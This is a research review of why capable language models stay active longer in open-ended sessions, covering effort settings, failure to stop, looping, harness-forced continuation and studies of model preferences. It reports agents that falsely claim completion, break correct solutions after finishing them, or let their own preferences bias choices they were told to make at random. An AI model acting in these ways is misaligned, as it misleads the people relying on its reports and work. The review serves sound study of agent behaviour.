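Models often ran longer at higher effort settings, even when they didn't need to. On software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, its average run grew from 14.7 turns to 28.4 as effort rose. Some of the extra work was checking. On terminal tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. Changing the setting can therefore nearly double a model's activity on tasks it could already do.

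Turning reasoning off altogether had a different effect. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it took 21.5 turns with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, apparently making up for less thought with more steps. If the same happened in free time, the weaker models in Wang and colleagues' study, which mostly didn't reason, should have had longer sessions. In that case their reasoning settings would have hidden part of the link between capability and turns instead of creating it. (Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per setting, so the exact figures are rough, but a fourfold difference is large.)

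Models can also differ in activity when their effort and success are similar. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro performed about equally well at high effort, but in the basic version of the test Sonnet averaged 16.4 actions on the later tasks and Gemini averaged 9.8. Ability and the effort setting don't readily explain that gap, but different training or a different disposition might.

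More output doesn't always mean more useful work. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for text and tool calls that an agent didn't need, such as restated plans and repeated look-ups. Removing 41–46% of Kimi-K3's reasoning while it worked largely preserved its performance. Across six models, waste varied more with the task and the agent's setup than with the model.

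All of these agents had assigned tasks, so their results show how effort can affect the length of a run, but not how it affects what agents do in free time. Comparisons between models can also be misleading. Across ten models in *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, those that wrote more reasoning succeeded less often (rank correlation −0.70). Yet when each model's effort was raised from low to high, five models improved, four were unchanged, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse, with its success rate falling from 13.5% to 3.0%. It got stuck in repetitive reasoning and reached the twenty-step limit in 91.9% of the rounds it failed. On a chart of steps per session, those rounds would make it look like one of the most active models.

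## Do models keep going because they fail to stop?

A session may be long only because the model failed to end it. To stop, a model has to produce a particular output at the right moment, and some models are bad at this. Weaker ones often get stuck and repeat themselves, and many coding agents keep checking work they have already finished. Failure to stop explains repetitive sessions well, but not sessions where a model keeps starting new projects or building on old ones.

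### What stopping takes

A language model writes one token at a time and can end its turn by producing an end-of-turn token. To end the session, it may also have to reply without calling a tool, or call a "done" tool. Before doing any of this, it has to recognise that there is nothing more to do.

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether models completed a task and whether they recognised that they had. Twenty models did tasks in simulated houses, such as switching on a lamp, and then had to file a report. They saw only first-person images and were not told whether an action had worked. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of 1,000 episodes, but Doubao also reported correctly in 37.1% of episodes and InternVL in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL reached the goal, it never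 filed a report and mostly kept moving around the house until its steps ran out. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in four episodes.

GPT-5.4 tended to make the opposite mistake. In 54.0% of its episodes it filed a report that the state of the house contradicted, compared with 24.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These two models share the top Intelligence Index score in Wang and colleagues' list, so models that look equally capable can differ greatly in how well they judge when to stop. (Some of the difference may come from how well they interpret images.)

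Recognising the end is harder in a free session, because nothing defines it. A model that has drawn a fractal is finished only if it had planned nothing else. GPT-4.1-mini finished its assigned summaries quickly, so it could stop when given a clear task. But when Kozachek and Srivastava told it only to see what needed doing, it never called the finish action in sixty runs, and in 82% of them it wrote that it needed an instruction. It had to take an action on every turn, so rereading a file may have been the closest it could get to waiting.

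Sessions with the same turn count can therefore continue for different reasons. A model may be able to stop but choose to start something else. It may be looping, repeating itself without making progress. Or the harness may force it to continue by answering every attempt to stop with another prompt.

### Loops

In Kozachek and Srivastava's runs, the models spent more than three times as many turns rereading files as reading the records for the first time. A high turn count is a sign of weakness in the clearest loops, such as Llama-3.1-8B's fifty turns of rewriting one summary.

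But weak models don't always keep going. Under the vague instruction, the small model Apertus-8B called the finish action in 90% of its runs, more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 57%. The other eight models each did so in at most 7%. The models' ranking by how often they called the action was also fairly stable. It correlated at 0.87 between the nearly empty folder and the public-service records, the highest of the six measures the researchers compared.

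Loops can sustain themselves because a model continues the text it has received, and repetitive text makes more repetition likely. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes how a reasoning model can get trapped when its output becomes a premise for producing the same output again. The reasoning begins to repeat before the wording does, usually after the model reaches an impasse.

Larger models seem less prone to looping. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested open reasoning models and found that, at low temperature, those with more capacity looped less. Models looped more on harder problems, and small models trained on a larger model's outputs could loop far more than the larger model did. Raising the temperature reduced looping, so Wang and colleagues' setting of 1.0 should have produced less of it than Szeider's settings of 0 to 0.2. These results concern loops within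 a single response, but the text that accumulates over a session could also cause looping.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the weakest models tended to have the shortest sessions. They should have had the longest if looping were the main cause of long sessions.

### Working past the end

Coding agents often overrun in a less obvious way. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved an agent's code after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. If the code first passes at step $F$ and the agent stops at step $S$, the lag and its share of the run are

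$$TL = S - F, \qquad NTL = \frac{S-F}{S}$$

An agent that first writes correct code at step 9 and stops at step 19 has a lag of 10 steps, or 53% of its run. The table gives medians for successful runs on one set of Python problems.

| Model | First correct step | Lag in steps | Share of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 10 | 54% |
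| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 6 | 36% |

Agents spent about half to two-thirds of these extra steps running tests and other checks. Some of this was sensible, since they couldn't see the hidden tests and had to check for themselves that the code worked. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct solution, depending on the model and the set of problems, the agent later broke it and ended with a wrong one.

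The newest models can also be slow to treat a task as finished. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had models act as customer-service agents and label each message with the stage the task had reached. Excluding formatting errors, GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task but only 48.1% of the time after completion, and all its wrong labels after completion named an earlier stage. Except in tasks that ended with a transfer to a human, it nearly always called the work unfinished until the customer indicated that the problem was solved, and a free session has no customer to do that.

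The same researchers found that whether a model claims to be finished depends partly on what it can still do. In a test of nine models, when they removed a tool the model needed and assigned the remaining step to another system, false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although just as much work remained. In a free session the tools stay available, which might make a model less likely to treat its work as finished.

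A model may keep going even when it recognises that continuing is pointless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that models with 7–8 billion parameters recognised when their tools returned useless results but kept making requests. Llama-3.1-8B partly followed a stopping rule, but only when the rule was in the prompt.

Agents also stop too early. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), agents resumed incomplete tasks, and under an ordinary controller they ended 40 of 66 runs without enough evidence that the work was done. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) calls stopping before the goal is met "premature termination" and continuing after the final answer "termination miss". Neither error is easy to identify in free time, when a model has no set goal and doesn't have to give an answer.

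### When the harness forces a session to continue

The thirty-hour sessions in *Is this machine playing?* depended on forced continuation. The model often signalled that it was done and ended its turn, and each time the harness replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The system prompt had warned the agent about this automatic reply and told it not to waste time in an endless exchange with it. The time of each agent's first attempt to stop would therefore measure persistence better than the length of its run.

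Even with these prompts, the agents did not stay active on their own. The coding software summarised the conversation whenever it grew too long, but after a few hours an agent became less active and often fell into a loop of idling. Starting a fresh conversation every hour helped. The agents kept their notes, so they presumably hadn't run out of things to do, and the accumulated conversation seems a more likely cause of the idling. (The hourly reset of the island may have helped too.)

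Some agents did nothing without ending the session. The builder of the spiral galaxy, for example, wrote single dots, which was about as close as an agent could come to stopping. The researchers label these periods "resting" because the agents often described them as a deliberate break.

A harness can also prolong a session by accident. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned 6,549 agent projects for loops with no effective limit and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects. In one project, the program called the model again whenever its reply contained a tool call, so the loop could end only if the model stopped calling tools. Each web search also made the conversation longer. A model that rarely stops by itself could run up a large bill there, but with a ten-turn cap the same model would only look active.

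### Ten hours with nothing to do

In *Does AI Get Bored?* (September 2025), Tim Kellogg described an informal test he ran to see what models do when they have to continue. He reported impressions instead of counts. Kellogg told each model that it had "10 hours" to use however it wanted. The time used depended on how much the model wrote, and for GPT-5 ten hours equaled 100,000 tokens. The only reply a model received was the time remaining, such as "7 hours and 0 minutes to go".

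Most of the models fell into what Kellogg calls collapse, a long series of messages that were nearly identical or meant the same thing. Some kept asking what the countdown was for and offering to set a reminder. Moonshot's Kimi K2 drew one clock face after another. DeepSeek R1 sometimes broke out of the repetition by writing pages of calculations that converted the remaining time into minutes.

GPT-5 was the only model to get through entire conversations without collapsing. In one, it followed its own plan, inventing a programming language, writing a five-part short story and practising memory exercises. The smaller GPT-5 nano mostly collapsed, which fits the finding that larger models loop less. But Claude Opus 4.1, a large and capable model, also collapsed quickly. Kellogg suspects that training on multi-step work with tools matters more than size, partly because R1 did better than DeepSeek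 V3, the model it was built from.

None of these models could leave the conversation, so they may have repeated themselves because it was empty. A person who had to answer a countdown for ten hours would probably become repetitive too.

### Offering a way out

Giving a model an acceptable way to stop can shorten its sessions considerably. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models programming tasks that the researchers had deliberately blocked, for example by making the files read-only. In tasks that needed outside help, the models found enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs, typically within the first ten or so of their eighty steps. Still, 34.0% of runs continued until the steps ran out. That share fell to 6.7% when the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it. The tool made almost no difference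 to Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it.

Much of this overrunning came from agents that were able to stop. They could already end a run and report that their work was unverified, but many didn't until they had an exit meant for their situation. A done tool may work differently in free time, because using it means declaring that something is finished, and a model with no task may have nothing to finish.

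In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) let models leave conversations by calling a tool or writing a set phrase, or asked them directly whether they wanted to leave. On real conversations, three open models left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the method. Correcting for false alarms and for the use of transcripts from other models lowers the range to between 0.06% and 7%. Models left for various reasons, including abuse from users. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes left after a user corrected its mistakes, when it had lost confidence in its answers.

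These models could leave, but how often they did depended heavily on how the researchers offered the exit. Ensign and colleagues also note that a model can forget an exit described at the start of a long conversation, and that asking the model directly avoids this problem. Ten turns may be too few for this to matter, but in a session of several hundred turns, a model that never calls the done tool may have forgotten it.

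### What failure to stop can explain

Failure to stop could explain the link between capability and turns by itself only if stronger models were worse at stopping. The evidence on loops suggests the reverse, and the lags of the four coding models show no clear trend with capability. But failure to stop could still contribute in combination with ability, because a model can work past the end of a project only if it gets to the end. Suppose a weak and a strong model both tend to spend six more turns on a picture after finishing it. If the weak model gives up on turn three because its program won't run, and the strong model finishes, only the strong model takes the extra turns. With a cap of ten turns, a six-turn lag could account for most of a session.

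In that case, most of the strong model's later turns should be checks and small changes, but some of what the island agents did doesn't fit that description. One started a simple throwing and catching game in its sixth hour and returned to it in several later hours, adding heights, timing rules and objects until it had its own versions of juggling. Another celebrated a "50-cycle juggling marathon", then worked out that the catches had been too quick to be genuine. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. The harness kept these agents running, but they could have answered its prompts with dots or built the same tower every hour.

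Varied activity doesn't rule out failure to stop, because a model can drift from one subject to another without making progress. The stricter juggling rules are better evidence against it, because they depended on what an earlier step had achieved. A fractal recoloured on every turn is harder to interpret. Each version builds on the last, but a model that couldn't tell when its picture was finished would produce the same series.

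## Do models prefer some activities to others?

A model may also keep going because it prefers what it is doing to stopping. Turn counts can't show this, so the best evidence comes from experiments where a model chooses between two options and then has to act on its choice. These experiments have found fairly stable preferences between tasks, and stronger models tend to show them more clearly. But most of these preferences concern which task a model does, not how much it does, and they often have little effect on behaviour outside those experiments.

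### Short and long jobs

Wang and colleagues had each model choose between two lists of items for the same task, one twice as long as the other. The three tedious tasks were converting temperatures to Celsius, converting numbers to Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically. The three creative tasks were writing crossword clues, inventing funny expansions of acronyms and writing metaphors. The shorter list had 5 to 80 items, or 1 to 16 for metaphors. Each model made 150 choices per task.

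A model might pick the shorter list just to avoid a long output. To separate this from an aversion to tedium, the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks over the same range of output lengths. For each model and task, they fitted a curve to the choices:

$$P(\text{shorter}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b \log_2 T)}}$$

Here $T$ is the average number of tokens the model needs for the shorter list, $a$ sets its general leaning towards shorter lists, and $b$ sets how much that leaning changes each time the length doubles. The average height of the curve, $\bar{P}$, summarises the choices over the lengths typical of that model. The tedium gap is then

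$$\Delta = \bar{P}_{\text{tedious}} - \bar{P}_{\text{creative}}$$

The gap is 0.30 for a model that picks the shorter list 80% of the time for tedious tasks and 50% of the time for creative ones, and zero for a model that avoids long outputs equally for both kinds of task.

The gap rises with capability, though the evidence is reasonably good only for the nine models that always reason. Among these, the gap's correlation with the Intelligence Index is 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.96, p = 0.01), but the correlation falls to 0.56 and 0.50 when capability is measured by the two LMArena ratings, which is too low to be significant with nine models. The evidence is weak for the nine models that never reason. Their correlation with the Intelligence Index is 0.58 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.90, p = 0.10), and the rank correlation is only 0.28.

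The gap can grow because a model avoids long tedious lists more or because it avoids long creative lists less. In the non-reasoning models, it grows because stronger models pick the short tedious list more often. In the reasoning models, stronger models also pick the long creative list more often. Of the forced-choice results, this is the most similar to the free-time result, since these models chose twice the work. But it appears in only one group of nine models. Across all twenty models, choices between creative lists have no relation to capability ($r$ = −0.03).

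Models may also avoid long, tedious lists out of caution. If a model gets each item right 99% of the time, it has a 45% chance of completing 80 items without a mistake and a 20% chance of completing 160. Creative tasks such as writing crossword clues carry less of this risk, because a dull clue isn't an error in the way that a wrong Roman numeral is. Comparing tedious with creative tasks therefore controls for length but not for the risk of error. Caution could explain the trend only if stronger models are better at anticipating their errors, which is plausible.

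### Questions that match the models' own essays

The models' most consistent preference in the study is for questions that invite the kind of writing they produce when left to choose. Wang and colleagues selected 180 real questions from Quora in nine categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice, and added a tenth category of 20 "leisure" questions. They made the leisure questions by giving Llama 3.3 70B the models' free essays and having it write a casual question that might have prompted each one. For the essay on fungi, for example, it wrote a question about what makes fungi so special.

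The researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If two questions have scores $R_i$ and $R_j$, the chance that a model prefers the first is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

Leisure questions ranked first for nearly every model, often by hundreds of points. A 200-point lead means a 76% chance of being chosen over the lower-scoring category, and a 600-point lead means a 97% chance. Concept explanations and troubleshooting came next, while product recommendations and ethical judgements scored low for all twenty models. The models' rankings of the ten categories were similar, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. Their rankings of the professional tasks were less similar, with a median of 0.53, and strong models' rankings mostly resembled those of other strong models.

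One objection is that models may favour text that is probable for them. The leisure questions call for the essays that models write most readily, so a model may pick the question whose answer it can most easily begin. A stable tendency like this is still a preference in the sense used here, but it may have nothing to do with leisure. Style may also contribute, because a language model wrote all of the leisure questions and models in the study preferred well-written questions. The researchers tried to reduce the difference in style by having Llama imitate the casual grammar of real Quora users.

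Leisure questions may also appeal to models partly because they carry less risk than the alternatives, since a reflection on memory or stillness is unlikely to upset anyone. In a separate analysis of 514 questions, models tended to avoid those whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. Such a question scored 310 points lower than an otherwise similar one, which means a model choosing between the two would pick it about 14% of the time.

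Even without these objections, a preference for leisure questions could not explain why stronger models do more in their free time, because weak models have it too, though it could help explain what models write about.

### Consistency and position bias

A model's choices show a stable preference only if they are consistent with some ranking of the options. If a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, its choices form a cycle, and no ranking fits them. Three pairwise choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a model choosing at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

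Stronger models produced fewer cycles when choosing between questions ($r$ = −0.67), and their preferences were more decisive ($r$ = 0.51). Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had already found a similar trend in stated preferences. They asked models to choose between outcomes such as a fall in global poverty and the gift of a kayak, and tested whether the choices fitted a utility function, which places every outcome on one scale of value. The fit improved as models became more capable. These outcomes were hypothetical, and Wang and colleagues' result extends the trend to choices that models had to act on.

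Both trends could partly result from the format of the choices. Many models lean towards the first or second option whatever it contains. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest position bias, with odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first of two equally attractive professional tasks. On those tasks, the average bias was 417 Elo points for models that never reason and 101 for the rest. Because the researchers randomised the order of the options, a model that always picks the first one produces as many cycles as a model that chooses at random.

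Wang and colleagues therefore recalculated the trends without the most biased models. The correlation between capability and cycles weakened to −0.60 for questions (fourteen models) and was only −0.25 for professional tasks (thirteen models, p = 0.42). Those thirteen models still range from 16 to 57 on the Intelligence Index, so a narrower range of capability can't explain much of the weakness. The confidence interval is wide, from −0.70 to 0.35, so a real trend is possible, but there is little evidence for one.

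The researchers consider the full results more representative, because choices that depend on the order of the options are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for judging whether a model chooses consistently, but less helpful for telling preference from ability. Comparing two long task descriptions without being swayed by their order is a skill, and a model that lacks it may have preferences the experiment can't detect.

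Position bias could also distort the tedium gap. A model that always picks the first option will pick the shorter list half the time for every task, so its gap will be zero. But among the nine models that always reason, the size of the position bias on questions is almost unrelated to capability ($r$ = 0.08), so it probably doesn't explain the correlation of 0.83 between their tedium gap and capability.

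### Difficult tasks and open-ended ones

If stronger models prefer demanding, open-ended work, they might find more to do in a free session. Anthropic has tested its own models for such preferences. According to *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?*, the system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that the model was strongly averse to harmful tasks and weakly preferred easier tasks to harder ones and free choice to set tasks.

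A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, tended instead to choose harder tasks. Anthropic described it as its most capable frontier model at its release in 2026, and had it choose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 synthetic ones. *Task Preferences*, which summarizes this part of the model's system card, reports that Mythos Preview's choices correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other model tested. It was also the first model whose choices had a statistically significant positive correlation with agency, which means roughly how much a task lets the model explore and decide for itself. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports the same results.

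This fits the idea that more capable models have stronger preferences for demanding work, but the comparison covers only one developer's models. A statistically significant correlation can also be small. Training on long, difficult tasks may make a model both better at them and more likely to favour them. More importantly, choosing a hard task over an easy one doesn't show that a model would choose a hard task over stopping.

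*Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?* describes a small experiment in which GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between twelve options, including "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like", without having to carry out their choices. Haiku rated doing nothing below many of the tasks, but above doing two of those same tasks in a row. Taken literally, these ratings mean that Haiku preferred some activity to none, but not more activity to less. The result is fragile because the sizes of the ratings changed substantially when the models answered in a structured format instead of free text, and the experiment tested pairs of tasks only in the structured format.

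### Whether preferences change behaviour

A preference can lengthen a session only if it affects what a model does when it isn't asked to choose. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* with five unnamed frontier models and 72 possible donation recipients. They first measured which recipients each model preferred, then gave it other work involving the same recipients in separate conversations.

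The models' stated preferences strongly predicted their advice to users who asked where to donate, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low. But this test differs little from the original measurement, because advising a user to choose A over B is very similar to choosing A over B.

Preferences had a much smaller effect on the quality of the models' work. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. One of the models that did better answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred. The researchers found no effect on tasks with a command line and web search, which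 are closer to a free-time session, but they had too few runs to detect a small one.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, made any effect of preferences easier to detect by using writing tasks where extra effort makes a visible difference. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a number of giant pandas. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of language models then compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes. Other pairs of prompts varied something other than the outcome.

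| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often the first version won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make every effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

A preferred outcome made no reliable difference to the quality of the models' work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The other rows show that the models could write better and that the judges could tell when they did. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, Ackerman adds that the models did no better when the two outcomes differed more in value. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives did not improve their work.

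A reader of the post suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes changed the quality of the writing in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' reasoning rarely expressed suspicion. This reply is good but not conclusive, because a model may write worse for a bioweapons project even if it doesn't believe the project exists.

The result counts more against preferences between outcomes than against preferences between tasks. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and varied the reward, so they tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. A model could be indifferent to the pandas and still prefer writing essays to translating. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for preferences between tasks. Models rated their motivation for individual tasks, then chose between pairs of those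 tasks in separate sessions and did the ones they chose. They more often chose the task they had rated higher. Ackerman points out that these ratings may be predictions of how well the model will do, which would make them a measure of ability.

Models may also have little room to vary their effort on some tasks. *Artificial Effort* (2026) found that offering incentives had no consistent effect on accuracy and concluded that models always exert maximum effort. That conclusion is too strong, because telling models to try harder improved their work in Zhou and Ackerman's writing tasks. But the same kind of instruction did not raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. A free session is more like the writing tasks, because a model can nearly always add something to a picture or a story.

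Other experiments have found preferences influencing behaviour where they shouldn't. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a user who couldn't decide. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked activities they had rated highly in a separate conversation, even when they had access to a clock they could have used to make the choice random. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This conflicts with the null results above, although the models could have been putting in less effort for recipients they disfavoured instead of more for those they favoured.

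The evidence that models avoid things is generally stronger than the evidence that they pursue things. Models refuse more often for recipients they rank low, write worse for harmful causes and pick the shorter list of tedious work, but attractive outcomes seldom make them work harder. Doing more in free time would require models to pursue things, where the evidence is weaker. However, Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences when they work for a user, and that preferences could emerge in more ambiguous situations. A free session has no user with a task, so preferences might matter more there than in these experiments.

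### How much the prompt and persona matter

Preferences can also change with the prompt. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models diagnose a patient as ill or not ill, or leave the decision to someone else. They separately asked for the probability of illness, and used the two answers to work out how heavily the model seemed to weight each kind of mistake. For example, a consistent model that weights a missed illness four times as heavily as a false alarm, and has to choose between the two diagnoses, will diagnose illness whenever its estimate of the probability is above 20%.

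The inferred costs matched 61% to 82% of the decisions, depending on the model. The costs that models reported when asked directly matched only 24% to 60%, so what models said about their priorities was a poor guide to what they did. Even the higher figures may overstate how well the inferred costs explain the decisions, because some models nearly always deferred, and assigning a low cost to deferring is enough to fit a model that always defers. When the prompt included the true probability, the match rose to between 90% and 99%, but the inferred costs also changed, so adding one number to the prompt altered the preferences that the experiment was meant to measure.

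Preferences may also not carry over from one setting to another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models appeared to give more weight to others and the environment in dedicated tests than in strategic games, where they favoured their own payoffs more than the tests predicted.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences inside two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose between pairs of tasks and calculated a utility for each task from the choices. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the utility from the model's internal activity:

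$$\hat{\mu} = w^{\top}x + b$$

Here $x$ is a list of numbers recording the model's internal activity as it finishes reading the task, and $w$ is the set of weights that best predicts the utilities. For tasks not used to train the probe, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 and 0.94.

The researchers could also change Gemma's choices by adding $w$ to its activations for one task and subtracting it from its activations for the other. Gemma chose the first task about 1% of the time when they pushed against it and about 99% of the time when they pushed for it. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. This is the best evidence that a preference can be an internal state that influences a model's choices, rather than just a pattern in its answers. The same method did not work in Qwen, so the result may not hold for models in general.

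Gemma's preferences depended on the persona it was playing. With no special prompt, the probe scored harmless tasks higher than harmful ones, but the order reversed when the prompt gave Gemma an evil persona. The probe worked to some extent across all seven personas tested, so they seem to share some of the mechanism behind preferences, but the researchers found no clear set of preferences common to all of them.

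The preferences that models show in free-time sessions may therefore belong to the assistant character they learn to play in post-training. A different character could have different tastes, and perhaps a different tendency to keep going. Instructing the island agents to be curious could have changed their character in this way, although Opus 4.7's activities were about as varied without that instruction.

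## Which experiments could separate preference from ability?

To separate preference from ability, trained habits and failure to stop, researchers need to change one at a time, or at least record what ended each session. Psychologists and animal-welfare researchers face a similar problem, because the behavior of a person or a hen depends on ability as well as preference. Some of their methods would work for language models with a few changes.

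### Two ways for a session to end

Suppose that on each turn a session breaks down with probability $f$ because the model can't recover from an error. If it doesn't break down, the model chooses to stop with probability $c$. The session then continues with probability

$$q = (1-f)(1-c)$$

and lasts $1/(1-q)$ turns on average if there is no turn cap. A model with $f = 0.1$ and $c = 0$ never chooses to stop, and a model with $f = 0$ and $c = 0.1$ never breaks down. Both average ten turns. They also have the same mix of short and long sessions, so turn counts can't tell them apart however many sessions the experimenter runs.

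Recording why each session ended does tell them apart. If a model takes $N$ turns in total, $B$ of its sessions break down and $D$ end by choice, the estimates are

$$\hat{f} = \frac{B}{N}, \qquad \hat{c} = \frac{D}{N-B}$$

For example, suppose twenty sessions contain 100 turns in total, and six sessions break down, ten end by choice and four reach the cap. Then $\hat{f}$ is 6% and $\hat{c}$ is about 11%. Without a cap, this model would average 6.3 turns per session, or 9.4 if no session broke down. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 3% to 13% for $f$ and 6% to 18% for $c$, so twenty sessions are too few to show which is larger.

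Wang and colleagues logged voluntary stops separately from capped sessions, but a model that gives up after three failed commands may also call the done tool. One could count a stop after repeated failures as a breakdown. This would still misclassify some sessions, since a model might abandon a project it could have rescued.

Asking models why they stopped is less reliable. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave eight models a version of the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. At each of twenty steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the run or wait for a larger one. About one in six of the 84,540 runs ended early. The agents' reasoning before these early stops mostly expressed craving (37.4%) or weighed costs and benefits (34.4%). Another 10.6% expressed fatigue, and 1.6% showed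 confusion about the rules, which would count as a lack of ability. But agents playing a child expressed craving 53.8% of the time, and agents playing a senior weighed costs and benefits 63.8% of the time. The reasons agents gave matched their roles, so they are weak evidence of what caused the stop.

The probability of stopping may also change during a session, and such a change is easy to misjudge. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the risk falls. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the success rates behind this conclusion can't support it, because a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same rates.

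Free sessions could mislead in the same way. Suppose half of a model's sessions have a 50% chance of ending on each turn and the other half have a 5% chance. About 28% of all sessions end on the first turn, but only 8% of those that reach turn five end there. This can look as if the model is becoming absorbed in its work, but the rate falls only because most of the sessions that were likely to end have already ended.

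### Establishing ability first

An experimenter could check that models are able to work through a long session before letting them choose when to stop. Every model would get a fifty-turn job on an empty computer, and only those that finished it would get free sessions with a done tool. If the stronger models still did more, trouble with the computer would be a poor explanation. Researchers took the same precaution in *Cows are highly motivated to access a grooming substrate*. Each cow had to open a gate with 7 kg attached before they measured how hard it would push the gate to reach a mechanical brush. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also starts with capability tests, because an agent that keeps failing may be pursuing a goal that it can't reach.

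The ability test needs to be about as long as the free session. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple calculations in which each step used the previous result. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48 steps. In a follow-up, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A model that works well for ten turns may therefore do worse in a longer session with more text to keep track of.

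An assigned job also doesn't test whether a model can think of something to do. Offering a list of projects in the free session, with stopping as an option, would make the result depend less on that ability.

Another way to check ability is to tell a model to persist. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures tendencies such as risk aversion by instructing models to show them at seven levels, from −3 to +3, and comparing the results with what the models do unprompted. The same could be done for persistence. If a weak model runs for fifty turns when told to keep exploring but stops after four when left to choose, it was able to continue. If it stops after four turns either way, it may lack the ability to continue or be bad at following the instruction.

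Giving models simpler tools would test whether ability explains the link between capability and activity. If it does, weak models should do much more with the simpler tools and strong models only slightly more. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) had models write YES or NO beside each tool's name instead of using a strict format such as JSON, and their accuracy in calling tools rose from 69.1% to 87.5%.

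The easiest tool-calling format differs between models. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) tested fourteen models that called tools by writing code. Eleven did at least as well as with JSON, but three older GPT models did worse. The format also affects the turn count, because a program can make a series of dependent calls in one turn, while JSON calling needs a turn for each one. An experiment would be fairer if it let each model use the format it handles best and counted actions instead of turns.

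### How much of its ability a model uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, developed a measure that takes ability into account. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

$$GD = \frac{E[R_{\text{actual}}] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}{E[R_{\text{full}}] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

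Here $E[R_{\text{actual}}]$ is the model's average score on a task, $E[R_{\text{random}}]$ is the average score from random actions, and $E[R_{\text{full}}]$ is the average score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A weak model that makes full use of its abilities can score 1, much higher than a strong model that doesn't.

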